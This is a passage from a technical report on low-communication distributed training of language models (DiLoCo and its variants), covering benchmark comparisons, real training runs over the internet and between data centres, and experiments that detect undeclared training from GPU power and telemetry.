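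Both teams also tested longer training, because developers now usually train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens and got a loss of 2.45 with either method. Charles and colleagues trained on up to 16 times the 20-token baseline, with at most four islands, and saw much the same pattern as before without adjusting any settings.

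### Failures and idle time

How much idle time DiLoCo saves depends on the network. Charles and colleagues simulated training a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, where each step took 26 seconds. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, data-parallel training needed a 324 Gbit/s link between sites, while DiLoCo synchronizing every 100 steps needed 34 Gbit/s. A developer whose chips all share a fast local network would save little idle time by using DiLoCo.

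Hardware failures can waste training time on any network. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* measures this waste through goodput, the share of a cluster's time spent on useful training steps. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a chip in a cluster of 1.2 million would fail every 26 seconds. They generated a schedule of such failures and calculated the goodput. They then trained real models on a cluster on the order of a thousand chips, shrinking the batch whenever the schedule removed chips.

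The data-parallel baseline was strong because it was "elastic", meaning that it could drop broken chips and continue with the rest, though every chip had to pause while the system rearranged itself. With 1.2 million simulated chips, its goodput was 58%, compared with 27% for ordinary training without elasticity. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners reached 88%, because a failure paused only one learner. At 58% goodput, a run takes about one and a half times as long as at 88%.

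The advantage shrinks on smaller clusters. With 150,000 chips, goodput was 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 88% for data-parallel training, so Decoupled DiLoCo would finish about 10% sooner. By the team's rule of thumb, M learners achieve the same goodput as a single data-parallel job with M times fewer chips. The figures fit this rule: eight learners on 1.2 million chips and one job on 150,000 both reach 88%. All of these goodputs come from a failure model that the team calls aggressive. They are good evidence about the design, but they are not measurements of a real cluster of that size.

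The resulting models barely differed in quality. The team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and averaged its scores on seven text tests and seven tests with images.

| 5-billion-parameter model | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Data-parallel, 1.2 million chips | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
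| Decoupled DiLoCo, 1.2 million chips | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The data-parallel model scored 0.7 points higher on vision with simulated chip failures than without them. Failures are unlikely to help a model learn, so differences of this size are probably noise. Results were similar for a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters. Its text average was 68.4 with data-parallel training and no failures, and also 68.4 with Decoupled DiLoCo under heavy failures.

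The team also tested what happens when extra chips become available for part of a run, as they might at night. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on four learners, rising to as many as 16 for half of the computation. With the most learners added, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for data-parallel training, which had to stop and copy the model to every new group of chips. When only one learner joined, Decoupled DiLoCo became 10% faster than with no extra learners, while data-parallel training became 7% slower. Test scores were about the same in all cases. A developer could therefore have good commercial reasons to run a job whose participants change from hour to hour.

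### The nanochat dispute

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against DiLoCo. Nanochat is a small open-source program by Andrej Karpathy that covers every stage of building a chatbot, from pretraining on general text, through a middle stage that adds dialogues, to fine-tuning on example answers. Acker and colleagues trained its 550-million-parameter model on eight GPUs, treating each GPU as an island. The islands synchronized every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 steps afterward.

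After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored somewhat worse than the data-parallel model on CORE, a composite benchmark (0.179 against 0.207). The gap was much larger after fine-tuning. On ChatCORE, a composite score for chatbots, the DiLoCo model scored 0.016 and the data-parallel model 0.119. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge, the DiLoCo model answered 24.7% of questions correctly, about the same as guessing, while the data-parallel model answered 33.0% correctly.

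Acker and colleagues then took the model pretrained with DiLoCo and used data-parallel training for the remaining stages. This didn't help, and the model's ChatCORE score was 0.014. They concluded that the islands' internal representations of text had drifted apart during pretraining, and that averaging them had done damage that later training could not repair.

They didn't measure the representations, though, and the higher pretraining loss may be a simpler explanation. Their DiLoCo run ended pretraining with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the baseline. They describe this as in line with earlier studies, but Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight islands. Charles and colleagues used different text and a shorter interval, so some difference is to be expected, but these factors alone are unlikely to explain a gap three or four times as large.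 The nanochat gap is also larger than the 0.13 gap between Charles and colleagues' data-parallel models of 550 million and 335 million parameters, the smaller of which was trained on less text.

Poor settings could explain the result. Acker and colleagues took their settings from the scaling-law study and don't report tuning them. That study used AdamW inside each island, while nanochat also uses Muon, a newer optimizer, and the best outer learning rate for one may not suit the other. Other researchers have combined Muon with DiLoCo successfully, so Muon itself isn't the obstacle.

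Decoupled DiLoCo replies in an appendix. It points out that the nanochat version of DiLoCo was already worse in pretraining, and argues that later training doesn't close a gap that opens at that stage. To test this, the paper applies the same fine-tuning to three of its 5-billion-parameter models.

| Pretraining | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GMMLU (many languages) | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
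| Data-parallel | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

No score collapsed, so DiLoCo doesn't always ruin a model for fine-tuning. Compared with the baseline, both DiLoCo models scored about three points lower on MMLU-Pro and higher on math, by 11.6 and 4.9 points. The team describes the results as comparable to the baseline and in several cases noticeably better, which is fair for three of the four tests but omits the loss on MMLU-Pro. The two DiLoCo models' math scores differ by almost seven points, so one model per method is too few to tell whether the MMLU-Pro loss or the math gain is real.

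The reply also doesn't explain why the nanochat model was only moderately worse before fine-tuning but close to guessing afterward. A moderate gap doesn't usually grow that much. Acker and colleagues could help settle the matter by stopping a data-parallel run early, at the same loss as the DiLoCo run, and fine-tuning that model. If it also fell to the level of guessing, the higher loss would explain the result; otherwise, DiLoCo would have done some damage that the loss doesn't measure. Neither team reports such a run.

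For now, the larger and better-tuned experiments deserve more weight, although people who developed the method ran most of them. The nanochat result still illustrates what may happen when a small team adds DiLoCo to an existing program and copies its settings from a paper.

### Memory and tuning

Plain DiLoCo needs extra GPU memory, but Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of this by fetching the extra numbers from the server's ordinary memory one fragment at a time. For a 100-billion-parameter model, each fragment requires about 22 GB. Douillard and colleagues estimate that fetching it takes less than 10 milliseconds, but their calculation uses 2 TB/s, the speed of the GPU's own memory. The connection to the server's memory is about thirty times slower. The transfer would still be short compared with a training step, which takes almost five seconds. A model of that size would occupy at least sixteen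 GPUs with 80 GB each, and if each fetched its own share, the transfer would take about 20 milliseconds.

Decoupled DiLoCo moves the extra numbers off the training chips altogether, to the syncer.

Tuning is more of a burden. Charles and colleagues tried five outer learning rates on top of the usual search over batch sizes and inner learning rates, and repeated this for every number of islands. The best outer learning rate depended on the number of islands and the interval, but hardly at all on model size above 335 million parameters. Developers can therefore find it on a small model with less compute and keep it for the large one, but they have to search again if they change the number of islands or the interval. The best rate goes up with longer intervals, which is surprising because the islands drift further apart between synchronizations, and that might seem to call for a lower rate.

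### Compressed messages and partial averaging

Rounding the outer gradients to 4 bits per value barely raises the loss, but rounding them to 2 bits or 1 bit raises it sharply. Decoupled DiLoCo compared different precisions on a 2-billion-parameter model under simulated failures. Relative to 16 bits per value, the loss rose by 0.09% with 4 bits, 32% with 2 bits and 83% with 1 bit. The vision average fell from 36.6 to 34.4 with 4 bits, but more than half of that drop came from a single test, MMMU, whose scores vary considerably from run to run.

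Leaving values out harms training more than rounding them. When Douillard and colleagues set part of each outer gradient to zero in a 500-million-parameter model, the loss became clearly worse, especially when they chose the values at random. SparseLoCo avoids much of this harm, probably because of its error-feedback memory, but when it synchronized every 100 steps it still had to send at least an eighth of the values to beat DiLoCo.

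Koneputugodage and colleagues compared several versions of Factored Gossip DiLoCo on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with slow networks. One version used only the overlapped averaging. Others also paused for an exchange with one random partner, and one of these limited the exchange to the 43% of parameters where disagreement seemed to matter most (the embeddings, the output layer and the first two layers).

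All the versions kept the chips much busier than DiLoCo did. Their training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's, and in some cases almost the same. The comparison was with DiLoCo rather than data-parallel training, so any shortfall adds to DiLoCo's own. The experiments also weaken the common assumption that training suffers more when the islands' parameters drift further apart. The measured distances between parameters followed the order that theory predicts for the versions, but the quality of training did not.

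### Where the cost rises

Charles and colleagues found that the gap at 550 million parameters grew with the number of islands, from 0.2% with two to 0.7% with four and 1.7% with eight. When the total batch is fixed, each island gets a smaller share of it, so its gradients are noisier. The islands' outer gradients are also nearly perpendicular, so their average gets shorter as islands are added.

Adding learners to Decoupled DiLoCo involves a trade-off between goodput and model quality. Going from eight learners to 16 raised the simulated goodput with 1.2 million chips from 88% to 93%. In training without failures, the same change lowered the vision average of a 2-billion-parameter model from 37.6 to 33.6. The way the system merges updates matters more as learners are added. The team chose to average the updates' lengths and directions separately. Plain averaging gave a vision average 3.4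 points lower with eight learners and more than five points lower, at 28.2, with 16.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, looked for better ways to merge the islands' updates by borrowing techniques from work on combining several fine-tuned models into one, which faces a similar problem. Two of the techniques delete part of each island's update to avoid conflicts. These did about as well as plain averaging when they deleted a tenth of the values, and did worse as they deleted more.

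A technique called Iso-C did better. It adds up the islands' updates for each matrix of parameters and splits the sum into independent directions, each with its own strength. It then gives every direction the same strength, so that a few don't dominate the update. Horoi and colleagues added momentum and named the result IsoLoCo. It beat DiLoCo at every number of workers they tried, up to 128, and its lead grew with the number of workers, but it still did worse than data-parallel training.

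The extra arithmetic takes time. A faster approximation speeds up the run by about 15% but raises the loss by about 0.45%. Horoi and colleagues call this increase negligible, though it is larger than the loss penalty for using four islands at 2.4 billion parameters in the scaling-law study.

IsoLoCo works on the sum of the updates, which an ordinary all-reduce can supply, so the traffic of each exchange need not change. But it could allow smaller islands. A run on 10,000 GPUs with eight islands has 1,250 GPUs in each, and their step-by-step exchanges cross many switches. With 128 islands, each would have about 78 GPUs, close to the 72 that some racks connect through fast internal links. An island that fits in one rack keeps its regular bursts of traffic off the switches. Horoi and colleagues tested models of at most about 1 billion parameters, so 128 islands may not work as well for a model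 that needs 10,000 GPUs.

**Longer intervals.** In an early experiment, *OpenDiLoCo* trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four workers, following its success with 150 million parameters. Data-parallel training reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 when it synchronized every 125 steps and 11.14 when it synchronized every 500, which means its loss was about 1.0% and 2.4% higher than with data-parallel training.

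The interval of 500 steps had worked for the smaller model, but the larger one used a batch four times as big and trained for half as many steps. Its workers therefore synchronized only 88 times, compared with 176 for the smaller model, and processed far more text between synchronizations. Comparing intervals by step count alone can thus be misleading. For these 2024 results, Jaghouar and colleagues used an outer learning rate chosen for a different setup, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

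In later experiments, the loss rose less as the interval between synchronizations grew. When Douillard and colleagues lengthened the interval of Streaming DiLoCo from 30 to 100 steps at 1 billion parameters, the loss rose from 2.48 to 2.50 with two islands and from 2.50 to 2.53 with four. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step performed worst, perhaps because an outer gradient that covers one step is mostly noise. At intervals longer than one step, the loss rose slowly with the interval, and more slowly for larger models.

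**Small models and short training.** The effect of model size is clear in the scaling-law study, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Training length also matters. With four islands, Streaming DiLoCo's loss on a 1-billion-parameter model was 2.2% higher than that of data-parallel training after 25 billion tokens and 0.8% higher after 250 billion. The four-island runs used a larger total batch, which accounts for part of both gaps.

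Decoupled DiLoCo shows the same tendency. After 26 billion tokens, its 2-billion-parameter model had a text average of 54.4, against 55.1 for data-parallel training. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it was slightly ahead, at 64.9 against 64.5.

The team's claim that Decoupled DiLoCo matches data-parallel training at every model size is accurate for text but too generous for vision. At 5 billion parameters and 72 billion tokens, the DiLoCo model scored lower on all seven vision tests, by 2.1 points on average. At 9 billion parameters and 141 billion tokens, it scored lower on six of the seven, by 0.9 points on average. Noise would not usually produce differences so consistently in one direction. By 1 trillion tokens the gap at 5 billion parameters had gone, so the most likely explanation is that DiLoCo learns some skills more slowly and catches up later. That delay would matter mainly to developers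 who can't train for a long time.

**Greater staleness.** A short delay does little harm. In Streaming DiLoCo with two islands, the loss rose by less than 0.2% when the islands received each average up to ten steps late. Letting every learner run independently did far more harm. The table gives the scores from Decoupled DiLoCo's test on mixed hardware, which trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens.

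| Rule for merging updates | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer mostly merged one learner at a time, which caused two problems. The learners kept receiving parameters that left out most of the others' recent work, and each merge used a single update, which is noisier than an average of eight. The experiment doesn't show which problem did more damage. The grace window restored almost all of the lost quality without reducing goodput.

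## Training runs between data centers and over the internet

Many of the experiments in the previous section simulated slow links and failures, but since 2024 several groups have trained models over real long-distance connections. They published timings, and usually benchmark scores and the models themselves, but apparently no recordings of network traffic. The traffic an observer would see therefore has to be calculated, mostly from the model's size and how long each exchange took.

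### Runs over the internet

In 2024, Jaghouar and colleagues tested OpenDiLoCo with four workers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, each at a different cloud provider. The measured link speeds ranged from 127 to 935 Mbit/s. The workers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model for 67.5 minutes at a time, then averaged their outer gradients for 5 minutes. The averaging took up 6.9% of the training time.

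Later that year the same company, Prime Intellect, trained a model nine times as large, with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 contributors supplied servers on three continents. Up to 14 servers took part at once, each with eight H100 GPUs, over links of 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s. Each server was an island that took 100 steps in about 38 minutes, then exchanged its outer gradient at 8 bits per value.

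The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the US, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when others were in Asia as well. The servers therefore spent 4%, 14% and 17% of their time waiting. (The report elsewhere puts communication at 2% to 10% of training time, which its own measurements contradict for the two longer routes.)

The finished model, INTELLECT-1, was usable but not strong for its size. Meta's first LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, are a fair comparison because Meta also trained them on 1 trillion tokens. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, so it should score about midway between them. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, compared with 35.1% and 46.9% for the two LLaMA models, and 72.3% on HellaSwag, compared with 78.2% and 81.1%. The training text differed, though, and nobody trained a data-parallel version of INTELLECT-1, so it is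 unknown how much of the shortfall came from DiLoCo.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, which anyone with suitable hardware could join. The run used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 per round and a maximum of 20. A validator checked whether samples of the submitted updates lowered the model's loss, then chose which updates to include.

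Each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs, the number in a typical AI server. Eight could hold a whole copy of the model because the software kept the error-feedback memory and AdamW's running averages on the GPUs only when they were needed. The participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then paused to communicate for an average of 70 seconds, which took up 5.5% of their time.

Covenant-72B averaged 69.6% on seven standard tests. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one cluster on 1.4 trillion tokens, averaged 69.3%, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained on 2 trillion, averaged 71.3%. Covenant-72B scored higher than both on MMLU and lower than both on HellaSwag. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Covenant-72B's last stage of training also included instruction data, which may have helped on some tests. Still, if training over the internet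 had seriously reduced quality, these scores would probably have shown it.

Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that another group trained over the internet with DeMo on 1.2 trillion tokens. It averaged 49.0% across their tests, below INTELLECT-1's 57.7%, and did no better than guessing on MMLU. Its training text also differed from INTELLECT-1's, so the scores don't show whether DeMo's compression caused the poor results.

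The newest run relied mostly on consumer hardware. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 contributed machines that kept joining and leaving. Agora splits the model into seven pipeline stages, so no machine holds all of it. It compresses intermediate results about a hundredfold and sends them between stages over the internet. Machines with the same stage average a small fraction of their parameters in the background. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100 GPUs, and its loss ended close to that of a centralized reference run.

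### Google's run between regions

In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on its own network, using 2 to 5 Gbit/s of long-distance bandwidth. This appears to be the largest run of its kind that a frontier laboratory has made public.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a run with one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. A training step took about as long as it did with all eight learners in one data center. Exchanging each fragment took no longer than a single step, so it could run entirely in the background.

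Douillard reports that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The team calls the comparison somewhat contrived in its paper, because a developer planning conventional training between regions would reserve much more bandwidth in advance. Google gives no token count or test scores for this run, so the evidence on quality comes from the controlled experiments, where Decoupled DiLoCo roughly matched data-parallel training.

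A chart in the announcement puts the required bandwidth at 198 Gbit/s for data-parallel training and 0.84 Gbit/s for Decoupled DiLoCo. These figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers, with one-second steps and 4-bit messages for Decoupled DiLoCo. They are not traffic measurements from the 12-billion-parameter run.

### What an observer could have seen

The first three columns of figures in the table are what the developers published. The last two are calculated from the number of parameters, the bits per value and the length of the pause.

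| Run | Link speed | Pause per exchange | Time from one exchange to the next | Calculated: data per island | Calculated: average rate during the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo | 0.13–0.94 Gbit/s | 300 seconds | 73 minutes | 3.3 GB sent | 0.09 Gbit/s |
| INTELLECT-1, three continents | 0.5–4 Gbit/s | 469 seconds | 46 minutes | 18.6 GB sent | 0.32 Gbit/s |
| Covenant-72B | 0.11 Gbit/s up, 0.5 down (assumed limits) | 70 seconds | 21 minutes | 2 GB sent, up to 37 GB received | 0.23 Gbit/s up, 4.3 down |
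| Google, 12 billion parameters | 2–5 Gbit/s | None | One training step | 1 GB each way at 16 bits per value | 1.6 Gbit/s each way if a step takes 5 seconds |

The figures reported for Covenant-72B are inconsistent. Each participant sent one value in 64, using 14 bits for the value and its position, so each message was about 2 GB. At the stated limits, uploading one message at 0.11 Gbit/s would take 143 seconds and downloading 19 at 0.5 Gbit/s would take ten minutes, yet the average pause was 70 seconds. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second instead of megabits. Either way, the stated limits are a poor guide to the run's traffic.

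An observer could have recognized INTELLECT-1's exchanges as separate events, because each one caused two to eight minutes of heavy traffic after 38 minutes without any exchange. Between exchanges, every server still sent a short signal to a central machine every two seconds to show that it was running, and a background process kept measuring the bandwidth between servers. When a new server joined, it downloaded the model from another server, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and the rest usually paused until it finished.

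The exchanges were also irregular, with some taking twice the median time. The software rearranged the ring to avoid slow links, so a server's neighbors could change. Each server sent only about 54 Mbit/s on average over a full round. A server present for the whole run would have sent about 17 TB, less than one group in the worked example sends in an hour.

Covenant-72B's exchanges would also have been distinct. As in Sarfi and colleagues' earlier internet test, participants exchanged updates through cloud storage, this time at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. They also fetched training text from online storage in the background. Flow records from one participant would show about 2 GB going out every 21 minutes, but not the other participants' addresses.

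Google's run probably produced no separate bursts. Two fragments were in transit at a time, so the traffic could be almost continuous, apart from the larger embedding fragment in each cycle. Agora's machines also communicate constantly, but in small messages, and the software can send each batch through different machines. To an observer near one of these machines, the traffic would look more like that of a busy inference service than that of ordinary training.

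These runs also show how large a model can be trained without sending traffic through network switches at every step. INTELLECT-1 and the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B used islands that could fit in one server. A cloud provider hosting one of Covenant's servers would not have seen the traffic bursts of ordinary training or the size of the run.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from scores, can make even more of the training hard to see, even if no one means to hide it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way on a global network that anyone could join. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that more than 800 machines took part, and that those generating the model's attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating it. Most of the computation was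 therefore inference, and the machines doing it had no gradients to exchange.

### Whether internet training can catch up

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI's growth, estimates that the computation used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. The largest decentralized runs still used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued from December 2025, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

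Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible. It starts from INTELLECT-1, which used about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Sending 4 bits per value and only a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times as large over the same links. Overlapping the exchanges with training would double the possible size again. Because larger models should also be trained on proportionally more text, computation grows with the square of model size, so a model 16 times as large would need 256 times as much computation.

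That would give a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, still well short of the frontier. The rest of the case depends on further methods that nobody has yet combined at that scale. Epoch AI also estimates that going from one island to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and extrapolates that 10,000 islands would need six times as much computation as centralized training. No experiment has used close to that many islands.

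Covenant-72B supports part of this argument, since its model was 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1's and its pauses were much shorter. It gives less support to the growth rate of 20-fold a year, which would have multiplied training compute by more than 50 in the sixteen months between the two runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1.

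The actual increase was just under fivefold a year, only enough to keep pace with the frontier. Agora's run came later and used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of INTELLECT-1's total. As of December 2026, no larger run over the internet appears to have followed Covenant-72B. A few runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest that the earlier pace has continued.

Epoch AI's main doubt is whether decentralized projects can gather enough chips. It looks at two precedents:

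- Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4's generation.
- The equipment of the Bitcoin network is worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a data center of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

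Epoch AI concludes from these cases that decentralized runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold, and that the current pace could last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years, which suggests the pace would last less time than Epoch AI estimates.

The starting point may also be lower. Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about a 300th of a frontier data center's. But Covenant-72B's batch size and timing imply at most 8 × 10¹⁶ with all 20 participants, so this run's speed was closer to a 4,000th of a frontier data center's. Lidin and colleagues also had to lengthen the training schedule partway through because fewer participants had joined than they needed.

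All this supports Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. That conclusion applies to networks of volunteers and small companies, but not to a frontier laboratory that spreads a run over its own data centers, because the laboratory already has the chips.

### Ordinary reasons for training this way

Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that these limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centers. A large developer that builds fast enough fiber links between its sites can still synchronize at every step, and the regular bursts would then appear on those links. DiLoCo-style methods let a developer use the connections it already has. Douillard notes that existing internet connectivity between data centers can provide the 2 to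 5 Gbit/s in Google's run.

Failures are another reason. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. That is one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. Google's failure simulations used a rate about six times as high, one failure per chip per year. Even at Meta's rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour if every failure halted all the chips.

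Google also wants to use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. New chips don't reach every data center at the same time, and a run that can combine two generations of chips doesn't have to wait until they do. Epoch AI likewise says that being able to reuse older hardware and tolerate failures is a key motive for Google's and Meta's research. For groups without a large cluster, pooling machines over the internet may be the only way to train a large model.

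Some design choices that might look suspicious to a provider had practical reasons. INTELLECT-1 sent its traffic through an encrypted private network, partly for security and partly because its communication software only worked between machines on such a network. The private network slowed the run down. Covenant-72B used cloud storage so that the validator could check updates and participants wouldn't need direct connections. Both projects operated openly. Prime Intellect ran a public dashboard during training, Covenant AI coordinated its participants through a public blockchain, and both released their models.

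Weak synchronization traffic is therefore poor evidence of concealment. As more developers adopt these methods for cost or reliability, a provider that treated every such job as an attempt to hide training would mostly accuse ordinary customers. The absence of regular bursts also doesn't prove that a customer isn't training. When a training run uses several providers, as OpenDiLoCo's did, each provider can measure only its own island and the traffic that enters or leaves it.

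## Experiments that detect training from power and chip counters

A chip that trains a model has to compute gradients and update parameters at every step, however rarely it exchanges them with other islands, and this work takes power. A provider that learns little from network traffic could therefore measure the chips' activity or the electricity they use. In 2026, researchers published four experiments on detecting training this way, with sensors ranging from a probe on one chip's power cable to a meter for a whole data center. None of the experiments included a run with DiLoCo or local SGD, so their implications for such training have to be inferred from how each detector works.

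### At the power cable

The most detailed signal comes from the cable that powers a chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU, and took about ten million readings per second (10 MHz). They made 930 five-second recordings of training and inference with 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers.

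Their classifier was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. It first decided whether a recording showed AI work, then whether that work was training or inference. It correctly classified 97% of recordings of models that were not in its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The forward and backward passes of a training step consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The optimizer update then reads every parameter and its running averages from memory, does a little arithmetic on each, and writes the results back. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would explain why the current briefly drops. They found that the update makes training especially easy to recognize, and inference has no similar step.

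Local training keeps this signal, because a DiLoCo island performs an ordinary update after every local step. Each model in the experiment ran on a single GPU, so there was no network traffic. In that respect, the GPU was more like an island between exchanges than a chip in an ordinary cluster.

Methods that compress gradients also have each machine update the weights. The exception is the classic asynchronous parameter server, whose workers only compute gradients. Nobody has tested whether the detector would recognize training on machines that don't perform the update.

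Longer training steps would require longer recordings. Every training recording in the experiment contained at least one complete update, and for three models Gargiulo and Kulp shortened the cycle to ensure this. At Alibaba, where a step takes about 30 seconds, a random five-second recording would include the update only about one time in six. Accuracy fell only to 95% with 38,000 readings per second instead of ten million, so a much slower probe would work almost as well.

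### Comparing a chip's work with a declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that needs no examples of training. Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 during permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and fitted a model to those recordings alone. The model scores how unusual each five-second window is compared with the permitted work. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in separate recordings of permitted work. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

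This check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. In a day of testing, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the GPU was idle for about 95% of those hours and generated text for only 29 minutes. No false alarm occurred in those 29 minutes, but the false-alarm rate during text generation could still be as high as six an hour.

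Such a check suits unfamiliar training methods, such as a DiLoCo island that nobody has recorded before. The island should trigger an alarm because its work would differ from the permitted work. But an alarm means only that the work is undeclared, and the monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI.

The check also depends on recordings of everything a customer may run. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the monitor flagged all of it. The monitor did worse when Kimpson fitted the model only to text generation but also used idle time to set the threshold. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so nothing would have alerted the verifier. The verifier could find this fault by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it.

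Kimpson tested one small model on one GPU, but a cloud customer who serves many models would have much more to declare. Heim and colleagues propose declarations that require no recordings.

Kimpson also trained the type of classifier Gargiulo and Kulp used on their data, then applied it to the new recordings. A version trained on ordinary workloads mislabeled 2.4% of prompt reading as training. A version whose data also included disguised training mislabeled all of the prompt reading. The two experiments used somewhat different equipment, which may have contributed to these errors. Even so, high accuracy on one set of recordings is weak evidence that a classifier will raise few false alarms on another.

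### In the chip's own counters

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses nine standard readings from the GPU itself, taken once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the connection to the rest of the server. The data covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work.

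The classifier, another random forest, was 98.2% accurate at judging whether a 30-second window was training. For ordinary workloads, its accuracy was above 99% on GPU models missing from its training data. It relied heavily on how the readings changed over time, because inference can resemble training in a single snapshot. On one GPU model, 101 of 286 inference set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

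The classifier's 3.06% false-positive rate would matter to a large provider. In the experiment, 97% of the windows it flagged were training, but so were most of the runs. If training accounted for only 1% of a provider's windows, then out of 10,000 windows the classifier would flag 99 of the 100 with training and 303 of the 9,900 without, so about three out of four flags would be false. Waiting for several flags in a row would reduce false alarms, unless the same non-training workload kept causing them.

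The training runs include 72 ordinary data-parallel runs and 152 with full sharding, all on single servers with at most eight GPUs. The runs closest to DiLoCo use gradient accumulation, in which the chips process several batches before they exchange gradients and update the model. The classifier detected every run in two groups of this kind, even when trained without any runs from the group being tested. A DiLoCo island should, if anything, be easier to recognize, because it still updates at every step, whereas gradient accumulation makes both exchanges and updates less frequent.

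The paper suggests that the classifier learned to recognize the exchanges of sharded training from traffic on the fast links between GPUs. But the nine readings don't measure that traffic, so any such effect must be indirect, perhaps through dips in power. Rarer exchanges between islands could weaken this part of the signal, but the exchanges inside each island would continue at every step.

If these results hold for DiLoCo, a provider with access to the counters could count the GPUs a customer is using for training. This would help when the flow records used by a tool like *LLMPrism* show only separate small jobs. The counters wouldn't reveal which GPUs belong to the same run. Their readings are also only as trustworthy as the software that collects them, and the paper says a deployed system would need tamper-resistant hardware.

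### At the facility meter

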